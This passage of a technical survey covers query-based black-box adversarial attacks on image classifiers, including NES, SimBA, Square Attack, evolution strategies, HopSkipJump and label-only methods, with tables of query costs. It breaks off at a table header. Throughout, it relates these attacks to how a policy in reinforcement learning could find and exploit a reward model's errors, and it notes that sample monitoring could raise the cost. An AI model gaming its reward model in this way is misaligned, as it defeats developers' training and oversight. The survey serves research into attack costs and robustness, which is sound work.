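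Ilyas and colleagues then used the same method on Google Cloud Vision, a public image-labelling service. Its list of labels varies in length from image to image, the full set of possible labels is not public, and its "confidence scores" appear to be neither probabilities nor any other familiar quantity. They started from a photo of a dog and ended with a picture that looks like a group of skiers, which the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed a change of 0.1 per pixel value. This example shows that an attacker can use scores without knowing what they mean, though one picture can't show how often the method would work.

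The 2017 version also describes an untargeted attack on the service. It started with a photo of a rifle and lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels, so that replacing "rifle" with "firearm" would not count as a success.

Price was an obstacle for such attacks. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand predictions after the first 2,500, so a million queries would have cost about $2,400 or more. A developer who trains a policy against a reward model pays only for the computing, and has to query the reward model anyway as part of training.

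### Keeping random changes that work

An NES attacker makes 50 queries before each change to the image. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which can change the image after a single query. The attacker picks a direction at random from a prepared list and adds a small step along it. If the correct class's probability falls, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries subtracting the same step, and if that doesn't help either, drops the direction for good. SimBA averages between 1.4 and 1.5 queries per update, and its code is less than 20 lines long.

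The directions on the list are all at right angles to one another, and the attacker uses each only once, so no step can undo an earlier one. This also limits the total change. After *T* accepted steps of size *ε*, its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is *ε√T*. Guo and colleagues used steps of 0.2, so 400 accepted steps give a length of 4.

They tried two lists of directions. Each direction in the first list changes one colour channel of one pixel, while the second list contains low-frequency wave patterns that change the whole image smoothly. On a ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the direction lowered the correct class's probability for 73% of the single-pixel directions and 98% of the wave patterns. The average drop was almost proportional to the step size, so the attacker doesn't need to choose the step size carefully.

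In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photos, the pixel version succeeded 98.6% of the time, with a mean of 1,665 queries and a median of 944. The wave version succeeded 97.8% of the time and needed fewer queries, with a mean of 1,283 and a median of 582. One photo took only 36 queries.

For targeted attacks, the wave patterns reduced the median number of queries from 7,038 to 4,854 but raised the mean from 7,899 to 8,824, and the success rate fell from 100% to 96.5%. With a smaller set of directions, most attacks need fewer queries, but a few images become very hard to attack.

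The paper also compares SimBA with the NES attack, and part of that comparison looks wrong. NES averaged 28,174 queries with 85.4% success on untargeted attacks, but 20,614 queries with 98.7% success on targeted ones. Any targeted success is also an untargeted success, so the untargeted attack shouldn't be harder. Guo and colleagues ran NES with its default settings, which may not have suited the untargeted task. SimBA's advantage in the targeted comparison, 7,899 queries against 20,614, is more believable.

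SimBA also worked on Google Cloud Vision. The attacker tried to remove the service's top three labels for each of 50 random images, and succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 calls per image. After the attack, the service labelled one photo of camera equipment as a gun. Google charged $1.50 per thousand calls, so the attack cost at most $7.50 per image.

To look for better directions, *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) built a list from the gradients of other networks trained on the same task. These directions worked much better than single pixels but only about as well as the wave patterns, whose number the attacker can tune. The paper concludes that the wave patterns may be about as good as any fixed list. If so, an attacker can choose good directions knowing only that the input is a photograph.

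### Square Attack

SimBA uses up its perturbation budget gradually, whereas *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) keeps the image near the edge of the budget throughout. The attacker picks a random square region and shifts each of its colour channels up or down by the full amount allowed. The attacker then queries the classifier once, keeps the change if it brings the attack closer to success, and otherwise restores the previous image. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains that the square shrinks on a fixed schedule, so early queries test large changes and later ones refine them.

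Andriushchenko and colleagues report that their untargeted attacks on ImageNet need 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter, the strongest recent attack of this type. SignHunter is also fairly simple. The attacker guesses the sign of every gradient entry, flips the signs in large blocks and then in smaller ones, and keeps each flip that helps.

Square Attack had a higher success rate than white-box attacks on some standard benchmarks, even though white-box attackers have access to the scores as well as the gradients. This can happen because some networks have input gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions, either by design or as a side effect of training. Scores can then be a better guide than gradients, as with the step function in the previous section. Attackers without gradient access are therefore not always at a disadvantage, and withholding gradients doesn't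 reliably protect a classifier.

SimBA and Square Attack use only whether the score went up or down, not by how much, and they discard every failed attempt. A policy gradient uses both the size of the change and the failed attempts.

### Evolution strategies that adapt their sampling

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared three methods under the same conditions:

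- **(1+1)-ES** keeps one candidate and adds random noise to produce another. The better of the two survives. The noise gets larger when more than one attempt in five succeeds and smaller when fewer do.
- **NES** uses the same idea as Ilyas and colleagues, but with a population of one instead of 50.
- **CMA-ES** (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples 25 candidates at a time and ranks them. It moves the centre of the sampling distribution toward the best ones, and also reshapes the distribution so that later candidates vary more in directions that have worked.

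CMA-ES resembles the training of a language model more closely than ordinary NES does, because it also changes how its samples vary.

Adapting the distribution requires a matrix with one entry for every pair of variables. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the matrix would have about 23 billion entries. Qiu, Custode and Iacca instead optimized 32-by-32 patterns, which need about 9.4 million entries, and enlarged them so that each value controlled a seven-by-seven block of pixels.

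With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded 70.7% of the time with (1+1)-ES, 89.8% with NES and 99.9% with CMA-ES. The median number of queries was between 17 and 21 for all three. For half of the photos, almost any blocky random noise was enough to cause a misclassification, so the choice of method mattered only for the rest.

The methods differed more on harder tasks. With a budget of only 0.01, the success rates were 22.1%, 35.7% and 83.5%. In targeted attacks, they were 6.2%, 4.2% and 77.1%. CMA-ES needed a median of 4,876 queries in the targeted attacks.

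The 4.2% for NES is far below the 99.2% that Ilyas and colleagues reported, but the two experiments ran NES under very different conditions. The limit of 10,000 queries is lower than the median that Ilyas and colleagues needed, and a population of one makes each gradient estimate much noisier. Qiu, Custode and Iacca suspect that CMA-ES did better because it used a population larger than one, but say this needs further testing. The result shows that a score-only attack can fail badly if its settings are poor, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a scorer is safe.

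### Attacks in 2026

The figures so far are mostly of historical interest. Dashtbani and colleagues reran several of the same attacks while testing a new defence, and their results for the undefended network are a better guide to how many queries the attacks need now. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photos, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The low query counts suggest that the attacks were untargeted.

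NES succeeded 99.3% of the time with a mean of 1,406 queries. Bandit, which improves its gradient estimate by reusing earlier ones and assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, averaged 428. SignHunter averaged 314 and Square Attack 74, and both succeeded every time. Only ZO-signSGD, which measures slopes from the unaltered image instead of from mirrored pairs, did much worse, with 79.2% success and a mean of 1,615. On three CIFAR-10 networks, Square Attack again succeeded every time, averaging between 115 and 261 queries.

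Of these five attacks, a random search from 2019 uses the fewest queries (dozens). In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) moved the search in six score-based attacks from pixels into a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step, working on a compressed representation called a latent.

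The attacker converts a photo into a latent and runs it backwards through the last five of the generator's 20 steps, which adds structured noise. The generator then removes the noise over the same five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attacker makes small changes to the latent, decodes the result into an image and queries the classifier. The attack uses at most 360 queries per image if the limit is 60 at each of these six points, and at most 720 if the limit is 120.

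Across eleven classifiers, average accuracy on the original images was 89.4%. The best basic version of the attack, based on ZO-signSGD, reduced it to 21.3% with 360 queries and 12.1% with 720. Four networks trained on adversarial images did no better, averaging 9.6% with 720 queries. The attacked images stayed realistic by a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, scoring 59.6 against 57.8 for the clean images (lower is better).

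The methods ranked quite differently in latent space than in pixel space. At 720 queries, Square Attack left average accuracy at 24.1% and SimBA at 70.8%. Changing one number or a small square of the latent lowered accuracy less than changing all of it at once. The number of queries an attack needs therefore depends on the space as well as the method, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these numbers to text.

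This experiment suggests that a policy might find a reward model's errors even if it stays among ordinary-looking responses. A diffusion model keeps images looking natural, somewhat as a KL penalty keeps text close to fluent writing, and the attack still found the classifier's errors within a few hundred queries. The analogy is imperfect because a latent, unlike a sentence, can change by tiny amounts.

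Some of the paper's strongest results are harder to interpret. Steering the generator toward the classifier's second choice reduced average accuracy to 6.1% using one extra query per step, but it can add visible features of the wrong class. If a picture of a cat has started to look like a dog, the classifier may not be wrong to label it a dog. Chen, Cheng and colleagues offer an alternative that searches for a small change to the generator's text prompt. It damages the images less but uses more queries.

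### What the attacks cost

The table lists targeted attacks first. "Per value" means that the budget limits each pixel value separately.

| Attack and source | Classifier | Goal | Budget | Query limit | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, all scores, Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Targeted | 0.05 per value | 1,000,000 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| NES, top class and its score, Ilyas and colleagues | Inception-v3 | Targeted | 0.05 per value | A large cap | 93.6% | Median 49,624 |
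| SimBA, pixels, Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Targeted | Average length 9.53 | 60,000 | 100% | Mean 7,899, median 7,038 |
| SimBA, waves, Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Targeted | Average length 7.04 | 60,000 | 96.5% | Mean 8,824, median 4,854 |
| CMA-ES, Qiu, Custode and Iacca | ResNet-50 | Targeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 77.1% | Mean 5,485, median 4,876 |
| SimBA, pixels, Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | Average length 3.98 | 20,000 | 98.6% | Mean 1,665, median 944 |
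| SimBA, waves, Guo and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | Average length 3.06 | 20,000 | 97.8% | Mean 1,283, median 582 |
| (1+1)-ES, Qiu, Custode and Iacca | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 70.7% | Mean 2,994, median 17 |
| NES, population of one, Qiu, Custode and Iacca | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 89.8% | Mean 1,496, median 19 |
| CMA-ES, Qiu, Custode and Iacca | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 99.9% | Mean 294, median 21 |
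| NES, Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Probably untargeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 99.3% | Mean 1,406 |
| Bandit, Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Probably untargeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 99.6% | Mean 428 |
| SignHunter, Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Probably untargeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 100% | Mean 314 |
| Square Attack, Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Probably untargeted | 0.05 per value | 10,000 | 100% | Mean 74 |
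| ZO-signSGD in a diffusion model, Chen, Cheng and colleagues | Eleven networks | Untargeted | No pixel limit | 720 | Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 12.1% | At most 720 |

Only rows from the same paper with the same goal are safe to compare directly. The SimBA rows use a different kind of budget from most of the others, and neither kind is simply stricter. A limit of 0.05 on each of 150,528 values allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 19.4, much more than SimBA's averages. But a single pixel step in SimBA changes one value by 0.2, four times what that limit allows.

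The means also cover different sets of attacks. Qiu, Custode and Iacca count every failure as 10,000 queries, so most of the 2,994-query mean for (1+1)-ES comes from images on which it failed. Its successful attacks took 88.5 queries on average. The means from Guo and colleagues and from Dashtbani and colleagues cover successful attacks only, which understates how many queries a method needs if it often fails. A low query limit also lowers these means, because it excludes attacks that would have succeeded with more queries.

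The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the classifier. In the experiments by Qiu, Custode and Iacca, CMA-ES needed a mean of 156 queries against VGG-16, 294 against ResNet-50 and 451 against Inception-v3. Guo and colleagues also found Inception-v3 harder to attack than ResNet-50, so the 2018 NES figures come from one of the more difficult targets. The diffusion row isn't directly comparable with the others, because that attack has no pixel budget and its figure is the accuracy that remains across all images.

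Despite these problems, the table gives a usable range of query counts. An untargeted attack on an undefended network takes tens to a few thousand queries, and a targeted one takes thousands to tens of thousands. One pass of the DeepSeekMath run described earlier would take about 9.2 million queries, or 64 per question. The total is about 800 times the median for the 2018 targeted attack. But 64 queries per question is slightly less than the average for Square Attack and far less than any targeted attack needed.

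Which of the two numbers matters depends on the reward model's errors. If each error works for only one prompt, the policy has few queries to find it, at least in a single pass. If the same trick raises the score on many prompts, as padding answers might, every query helps to find it, because all the prompts update the same weights.

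## Attacks that use only the predicted label

Some classifiers return only their top label, without a score. Suppose an attacker submits 50 slightly noisy copies of an apple photo in mirrored pairs, as in NES. All 50 come back as "apple", so the difference within each pair is zero, and the gradient estimate is zero too. The noise may have raised the score for "dog" in some copies, but the label changes only when an image crosses the boundary between two classes. Most photos are much further from a boundary than the noise can move them.

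Attackers therefore start from an image that already has the wrong label, which is easy to find if it doesn't have to look like an apple, and move it toward the apple photo while keeping the wrong label. Since the attacker has a wrongly labelled image from the start, researchers usually measure how close the image gets to the apple photo after a given number of queries.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks and natural photos. It works like this:

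1. **Start.** For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws random pixel values until the network's label differs from the original photo's. For a targeted attack, the attacker starts from a photo of the target class.
2. **Step sideways.** The attacker adds random noise whose length is a small fraction *δ* of the current distance to the original, then adjusts the result so that this distance stays the same.
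3. **Step inward.** If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves the image a small fraction *ε* of the way toward the original and queries again. If the wrong label survives, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise goes back to the previous one.
4. **Adjust the steps.** A smooth boundary looks flat from close up, and about half of all small sideways steps from a flat boundary should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attacker reduces *δ*. If about half or more do, the attacker increases it. The attacker adjusts *ε* in a similar way, and stops when *ε* has shrunk almost to zero.

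On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's final images were about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. The median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10^−7, compared with 2.2 × 10^−7 for Carlini and Wagner's strong white-box attack and 0.75 × 10^−7 for DeepFool, another white-box attack. But the Boundary Attack took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to finish. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients, and DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients.

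The attack uses most of those 1.2 million queries to shrink a change that is already hard to see. In one targeted example, the attacker started with a photo of a Dalmatian and altered it to look more like a photo of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a cat, but the network still labelled the image a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two of Clarifai's commercial models, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only the name that the service returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few images needed only tiny changes, but most needed much larger ones, which left slightly noticeable noise in some images.

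### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every rejected step, even though a rejection also gives information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejections as well. Each round of their attack has four steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** The attacker queries the midpoint between the original photo and the current wrongly labelled image, keeps the half of the line that contains the boundary, and repeats. This is a binary search.
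2. **Estimate a direction.** From the point on the boundary, the attacker tries *B* random directions *uᵢ*, all of length 1, and queries a point a small distance along each. The answer *φᵢ* is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. (In a targeted attack, only the target label counts as +1.)
3. **Step away from the boundary.** The attacker moves along the estimated direction, deeper into the wrongly labelled region, and halves the step until the label at the end of it is wrong.
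4. **Repeat.** A new binary search toward the original brings the image back to the boundary, usually at a closer point than before.

The estimate in the second step is

*v = Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) uᵢ / (B − 1)*

where *φ̄* is the average answer. This is the score-only gradient estimate from earlier with yes-or-no answers in place of scores, and *φ̄* is a baseline like GRPO's group average. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that, as the test distance shrinks, the expected estimate points in the direction of the true gradient at the boundary.

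The method only works very close to the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to the boundary. According to a bound in the paper, if the image's distance from a flat boundary is even a hundredth of the test distance, fewer than 3 in 10,000 random tests land on the other side. The rest all give the same answer, which carries no information about direction. The binary search therefore has to be extremely precise. Each query halves the remaining interval, so about 26 queries are enough to reach the precision the paper recommends for an image of this size.

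At the decision boundary, losing the scores does an attacker little harm. If the score is linear there, the sign of each change in score keeps a fraction 2/π of the information about the gradient's direction, so an attacker with only labels needs about 1.6 times as many queries as one with scores to estimate that direction equally well. Having to start far from the original photo and return to the boundary in every round is a greater handicap.

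Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared three label-only attacks on a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photos. The table gives the median length of the change to the image. A length of 10 means that each pixel value typically changes by about 6.6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
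| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump is clearly the best of the three, but it needs far more queries for targeted attacks. With 10,000 to 15,000 queries, its untargeted version changed images about as little as targeted white-box attacks did, though untargeted attacks are easier. Its targeted version couldn't match those white-box attacks within 25,000 queries. The paper suggests that starting from an arbitrary photo of the target class may leave the attack stuck in a poor local minimum.

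Another version of HopSkipJump minimizes the largest change to any pixel value. After 1,000 queries, it could fool the classifier on half of the ImageNet photos without changing any value by more than 16 of the 255 steps. On CIFAR-10, it stayed within 8 steps for about 70% of the images after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, however, the median change was still about 23 steps (0.091 of the full range) after 20,000 queries. NES, which uses the scores, typically met a tighter limit of about 13 steps (0.05) with fewer queries, though on a different network.

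### Building a score out of labels

An attacker can also turn labels into a number that changes gradually and then use a score-based attack. Ilyas and colleagues did this by making 50 copies of an image, changing each pixel value by up to 0.001 at random, and counting how many copies the network still assigned to the target class. All 50 copies keep the label when the image is deep inside the target class, but some lose it near the boundary, so the count rises as the image moves further in. This is the smoothing described earlier, which gave a step function a slope that an attacker could follow.

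The attacker then uses this share as the score in the attack that starts from a photo of the target class and gradually moves it toward the original image. On Inception-v3, with each pixel value allowed to differ from the original by at most 0.05, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images and took a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 230 times the 11,550 queries needed when the attacker sees all the scores, and 54 times the 49,624 needed when the attacker sees only the top class and its score.

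The factor of 54 arises mainly because each of the 50 points in a gradient estimate now needs 50 noisy copies, which raises the number of queries per estimate from 50 to 2,500. If nearly all the queries go into these estimates, both attacks make about 1,000 of them, so the artificial score seems to work about as well as the real one but takes 50 times as many queries to read. Later methods suggest that many of these queries were avoidable. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright say HopSkipJump needs tens of thousands of queries to make an imperceptible targeted change, though they don't report how many it needs to reach the 0.05 limit.

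Opt, the third attack in the table above, uses the distance from the original photo to the point where the label changes as its score. The attacker picks a direction and measures this distance by binary search. The distance usually changes gradually as the direction turns, so the attacker can estimate its slope from finite differences and turn toward shorter distances. But each measurement takes a whole binary search. A later version, Sign-OPT, usually makes only one query per new direction, at the current distance. If the label there is wrong, the boundary in that direction is closer.

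### Later attacks and the remaining value of a score

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, measured how many queries several untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 needed to reduce the median change to the image to a fixed size. The last column gives the share of queries for which the network returned the original label.

| Attack | Size of change | Median queries | Original label returned |
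|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | Length 10 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Length 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Length 10 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Length 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per value | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | 8/255 per value | 328 | 74% |

The Boundary Attack does much better here than in the comparison by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, where its median change was still 31.95 after 5,000 queries. The two papers may have used different settings or starting images, so the ranking of the older attacks is uncertain, but HopSkipJump beats them in both papers.

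RayS needs the fewest queries by far. The attacker moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, flips the direction in one rectangular block at a time, and keeps a flip if the image is still misclassified at the current distance. A binary search then finds the new, shorter distance. SignHunter, described earlier, also flips blocks of signs but uses the scores. It averaged 314 queries with a looser limit of 0.05. A median and a mean from different papers aren't strictly comparable, but for untargeted attacks of this kind, access to the scores seems to save few queries, if any.

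*ADBA*, a more recent label-only attack, saves queries by comparing two directions at an approximate distance, based on the median of typical boundary distances, instead of measuring how far away the boundary is in each. *ADBA* (2024) reports that the method significantly outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet networks.

Scores still gave a large advantage in the diffusion-model experiments by Chen, Cheng and colleagues. They ran HopSkipJump on the image generator's latents and compared it with their score-based attack on ResNet-50. After 360 queries, accuracy was 37.9% under the label-only attack and 20.8% under the score-based one. After 720, the score-based attack had reduced accuracy to 10.3%. The label-only attack got worse with more queries, leaving accuracy at 45.2% after 7,200.

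This odd result occurs because label-only attacks leave the image right at the boundary of the wrong class, where rounding the pixel values to save an ordinary image file can restore the correct label. More queries bring the image closer to the original but don't move it away from the boundary. An attacker could stop a little further inside the wrong class, so the experiment somewhat exaggerates the value of scores. The two attacks also had different limits, since the score-based attack could change the latent only within a fixed bound, while the label-only attack had no bound and tried to get as close to the original as possible.

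### When some queries cost more than others

All these counts weight every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic when a classifier screens for forbidden content, because a flagged query can lead to a review or a suspended account. Label-only attacks make many flagged queries, as the last column of the table shows. About half the queries in a binary search, or in random tests at the boundary, land on the flagged side.

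Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, therefore count the total cost as

*total cost = c × (flagged queries) + (other queries)*

where *c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to an ordinary one. They shift both the search and the random tests toward the side that the classifier doesn't flag, and give the rarer flagged answers more weight in the direction estimate. When *c* is 2 or 5, this helps only a little. When *c* is 100 or 1,000, changing the direction estimate alone makes the final changes to the image about 40% smaller for the same total cost. Penalties for failed queries can therefore make an attack more expensive, but the attacker can recover part of the loss by planning for them.

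### Pass-or-fail rewards

In some training runs, the reward is also only pass or fail, for example when a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. The policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every response fails, just as an attacker learns nothing from 50 copies that are all labeled "apple". In a group of 64, every response fails 53% of the time if each has a 1% chance of passing, and 94% of the time if each has a 0.1% chance.

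One pass is enough to change this. If 1 response in 64 passes, its advantage is about +7.9 and each of the others gets about −0.13, so the update strongly favours whatever produced the pass. The average reward is the pass rate *p*, which can rise gradually from 1% to 2% to 5% as the weights change, even though each response scores either 0 or 1. Ilyas and colleagues similarly got a graded score from labels by averaging yes-or-no answers over random variations of an image. In training, the variations come from the policy's randomness.

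HopSkipJump's binary search moves the attacker to a point where both labels are common among nearby queries, because queries that all return the same label don't show which way to move. DAPO does something roughly similar in training by keeping only groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. But a policy can't do a binary search, because there is no midpoint between two sentences. It also usually can't start from a known success, as all these attacks do, unless the developer supplies examples.

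An optimizer avoids much of this difficulty with a reward model, because every response gets a graded score. The attacks in this section succeeded with less information per query, which counts against the hope that scores give an optimizer too little information to exploit a reward model.

In training, too, a failed sample (a response that scores badly) normally uses only the computing needed to write and score it. Its negative advantage helps the training algorithm by making similar responses less likely, so it isn't a penalty like an account suspension. In the formula above, this corresponds to *c* = 1. A developer could raise *c*, for instance by monitoring the samples and stopping the run when suspicious ones appear, but a standard policy-gradient update doesn't include such a check.

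## Why so few queries are enough

The targeted NES attack from 2018 typically needed only 11,550 queries, about 4% of the number of values in each image (268,203). But in the standard theory of zeroth-order methods, the number of queries can grow in proportion to the number of values, and such an attack would then need millions.

### What worst-case theory predicts

*Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) studies methods that step along the Gaussian finite-difference estimate described earlier. For a function of *n* variables, these methods usually need at most *n* times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods. The result mainly assumes that the function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest point.

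An earlier version, *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011), gives the details. If the gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and the search starts at a distance *R* from the minimum, the average error over *N* steps is at most about

*4(n + 4) L R² / N*

The factor of *n + 4* arises because a one-direction estimate gets noisier as the number of variables grows, so the method has to take much smaller steps. When Nesterov tested the method on a smooth convex function, it needed about *4n* times as many iterations as the ordinary gradient method. He suggests the extra factor of four came from a cautious step size.

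Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* for noisy problems, where each function value depends on a randomly drawn example. They assume a convex function, a bounded search region and gradients of limited average size, and they let the optimizer evaluate two points on the same example. Getting within *ε* of the best value then takes on the order of *d/ε²* iterations for *d* variables, compared with *1/ε²* when gradients are available.

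If these bounds described real attacks, a white-box attack that takes ten steps would take about 2.7 million steps as a score-only attack. Real attacks take far fewer. The likely reason is that the bounds cover the hardest functions in a class and require a nearly optimal answer, whereas an attacker only needs a wrong label on a particular network. The non-convexity of image classifiers doesn't explain the gap, because Nesterov's bound for smooth non-convex functions also grows in proportion to *n*.

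### A poor estimate is good enough

With 50 queries in mirrored pairs, an NES attacker measures the slope along 25 random directions. The cosine between the resulting estimate and the true gradient is about

*√(k/d) = √(25 / 268,203) ≈ 0.01*

where *k* is the number of directions. A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 a right angle, so the estimate is about 89.4 degrees away from the gradient. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 67,000 directions.

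The attacker then uses only the signs of the estimate. In a linear model whose derivatives all have the same size, each correct sign raises the score by a fixed amount and each wrong sign lowers it by the same amount. If a share *p* of the signs is right, the attacker gets *2p − 1* of the effect of a white-box attack with the same budget. With 51% of the signs right, the attacker gets 2% of that effect, which is enough if the full effect is at least fifty times what the attack needs. This is only an illustration, since real derivatives differ in size and real networks are not linear.

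In the same model, using 25 directions gets about 50.4% of the signs right, which produces 0.8% of the full effect. Getting 51% of the signs right would take about 170 directions.

The gains also accumulate over steps. Errors in different estimates are independent, so they largely cancel, while the small correct part of each estimate points the same way. If the gradient never changed, averaging the estimates from all 230 or so steps of a typical NES attack would combine 5,750 directions. The average's cosine with the true gradient would rise to about 0.15, the share of correct signs to 56%, and the effect to 12% of the white-box maximum.

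The actual attack achieves less than this because it clips each pixel value to the budget after every step, which gradually erases the effect of earlier steps. In the linear model, an attack with steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05 levels off at about 3% of the full effect. Ilyas and colleagues also used momentum, a running average of recent estimates, which should recover some of the loss.

This accumulation would fail if the gradient changed completely at every step. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) measured how much it changes between steps of an NES attack, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The true gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so information from one step is still useful for the next few, though probably not for all 230.

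### How much effect an attack can afford to lose

This explanation requires the full white-box effect to be much larger than necessary, which seems to be true for untargeted attacks. In the Boundary Attack experiments described earlier, the white-box method DeepFool typically changed each pixel value by about 0.0003 on a scale of 0 to 1. A budget of 0.05 is about 180 times larger. If the score kept changing at the same rate over that range, 0.6% of the full effect would be enough for a typical photo, and even a single estimate from 25 directions would provide that.

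The network surely doesn't stay linear over such a range, so this calculation overstates what the attacker can do. Still, it fits the finding that some untargeted attacks need only dozens of queries. A targeted attack needs a larger share of the full effect, so it takes more queries.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related result for affine classifiers, whose scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an attacker can only change a *d*-dimensional input within a random *m*-dimensional subspace, the shortest successful change is, with high probability, about *√(d/m)* times as long as it would be without that restriction. When *m* is 1% of *d*, the change is about ten times as long, which people might still not notice. For the 5,750 directions of a typical NES attack, the factor is about 7.

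*Prior Convictions* tested how many signs an attack needs. For each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, the experimenters set some of the gradient's signs correctly and chose the rest at random, then changed every value by 0.05 in the resulting direction. With a randomly chosen 20% of the signs set correctly, the network misclassified more than 60% of the images. Random choice also gets half of the remaining signs right, so 60% of the signs were correct in total, which gives 20% of the full effect by the formula above.

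The noise probably caused some of these errors. In the experiments by Qiu, Custode and Iacca described earlier, blocky random noise with the same budget fooled ResNet-50 on about half of the photos. The 60% therefore overstates the value of the correct signs. But the experiment allowed only one step, and an attacker who takes many steps can succeed with worse estimates.

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019), which introduced SignHunter, repeated the experiment on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With correct signs for the 30% of values with the largest derivatives, the attack made the networks misclassify about 70% of the images. This condition is easier for the attack than having a random 30% correct, because those signs matter most.

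### Prior knowledge about the gradient

An attacker who knows something about the gradient in advance can improve on random directions. *Prior Convictions* first considers an attacker without such knowledge. Each measured slope gives one linear equation about the gradient, so 100 measurements give 100 equations in 268,203 unknowns. Least squares picks the shortest vector that satisfies all of them. The paper argues that this is the best possible estimate if the attacker knows nothing else, and that NES gives nearly the same answer.

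The two estimates nearly agree because random directions in hundreds of thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. If the directions were exactly at right angles and of equal length, the two estimates would point the same way. The paper's proof that they nearly agree is weaker than it sounds. It bounds the difference between how strongly the two estimates align with the gradient, but for 100 queries and 300,000 values, the bound is 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, while the typical alignment is only about 1/3,000 of that squared length.

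Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry then use two kinds of prior knowledge about the gradient. The time prior is that successive gradients are similar, so an attacker doesn't have to start each estimate from scratch. The tile prior is that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives, so the attacker can treat each 6-by-6 square in each colour channel as one unit, which reduces 268,203 unknowns to about 7,450. With 25 random directions, the cosine between the estimate and the tiled gradient is about 0.06, six times as high as before, though averaging over squares loses some detail.

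Their attack uses a method from bandit optimization, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the loss from that action. The attacker keeps a running guess *v* of the gradient and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction *u* and form two modified guesses, *v + δu* and *v − δu*.
2. Move the image slightly along each modified guess and query the classifier once for each.
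3. Shift *v* toward the guess that raised the classifier's loss more.
4. Move the actual image a small step along *v*.

The bandit attacks change the image after every two queries, whereas the NES attack in this comparison used 100 queries per step when the budget limited how much each pixel value could change. The table shows results for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 random images and at most 10,000 queries per image. The last column covers only images on which NES succeeded, so it excludes the harder images on which only the bandit attacks succeeded.

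| Budget | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries per success | Mean queries where NES succeeded |
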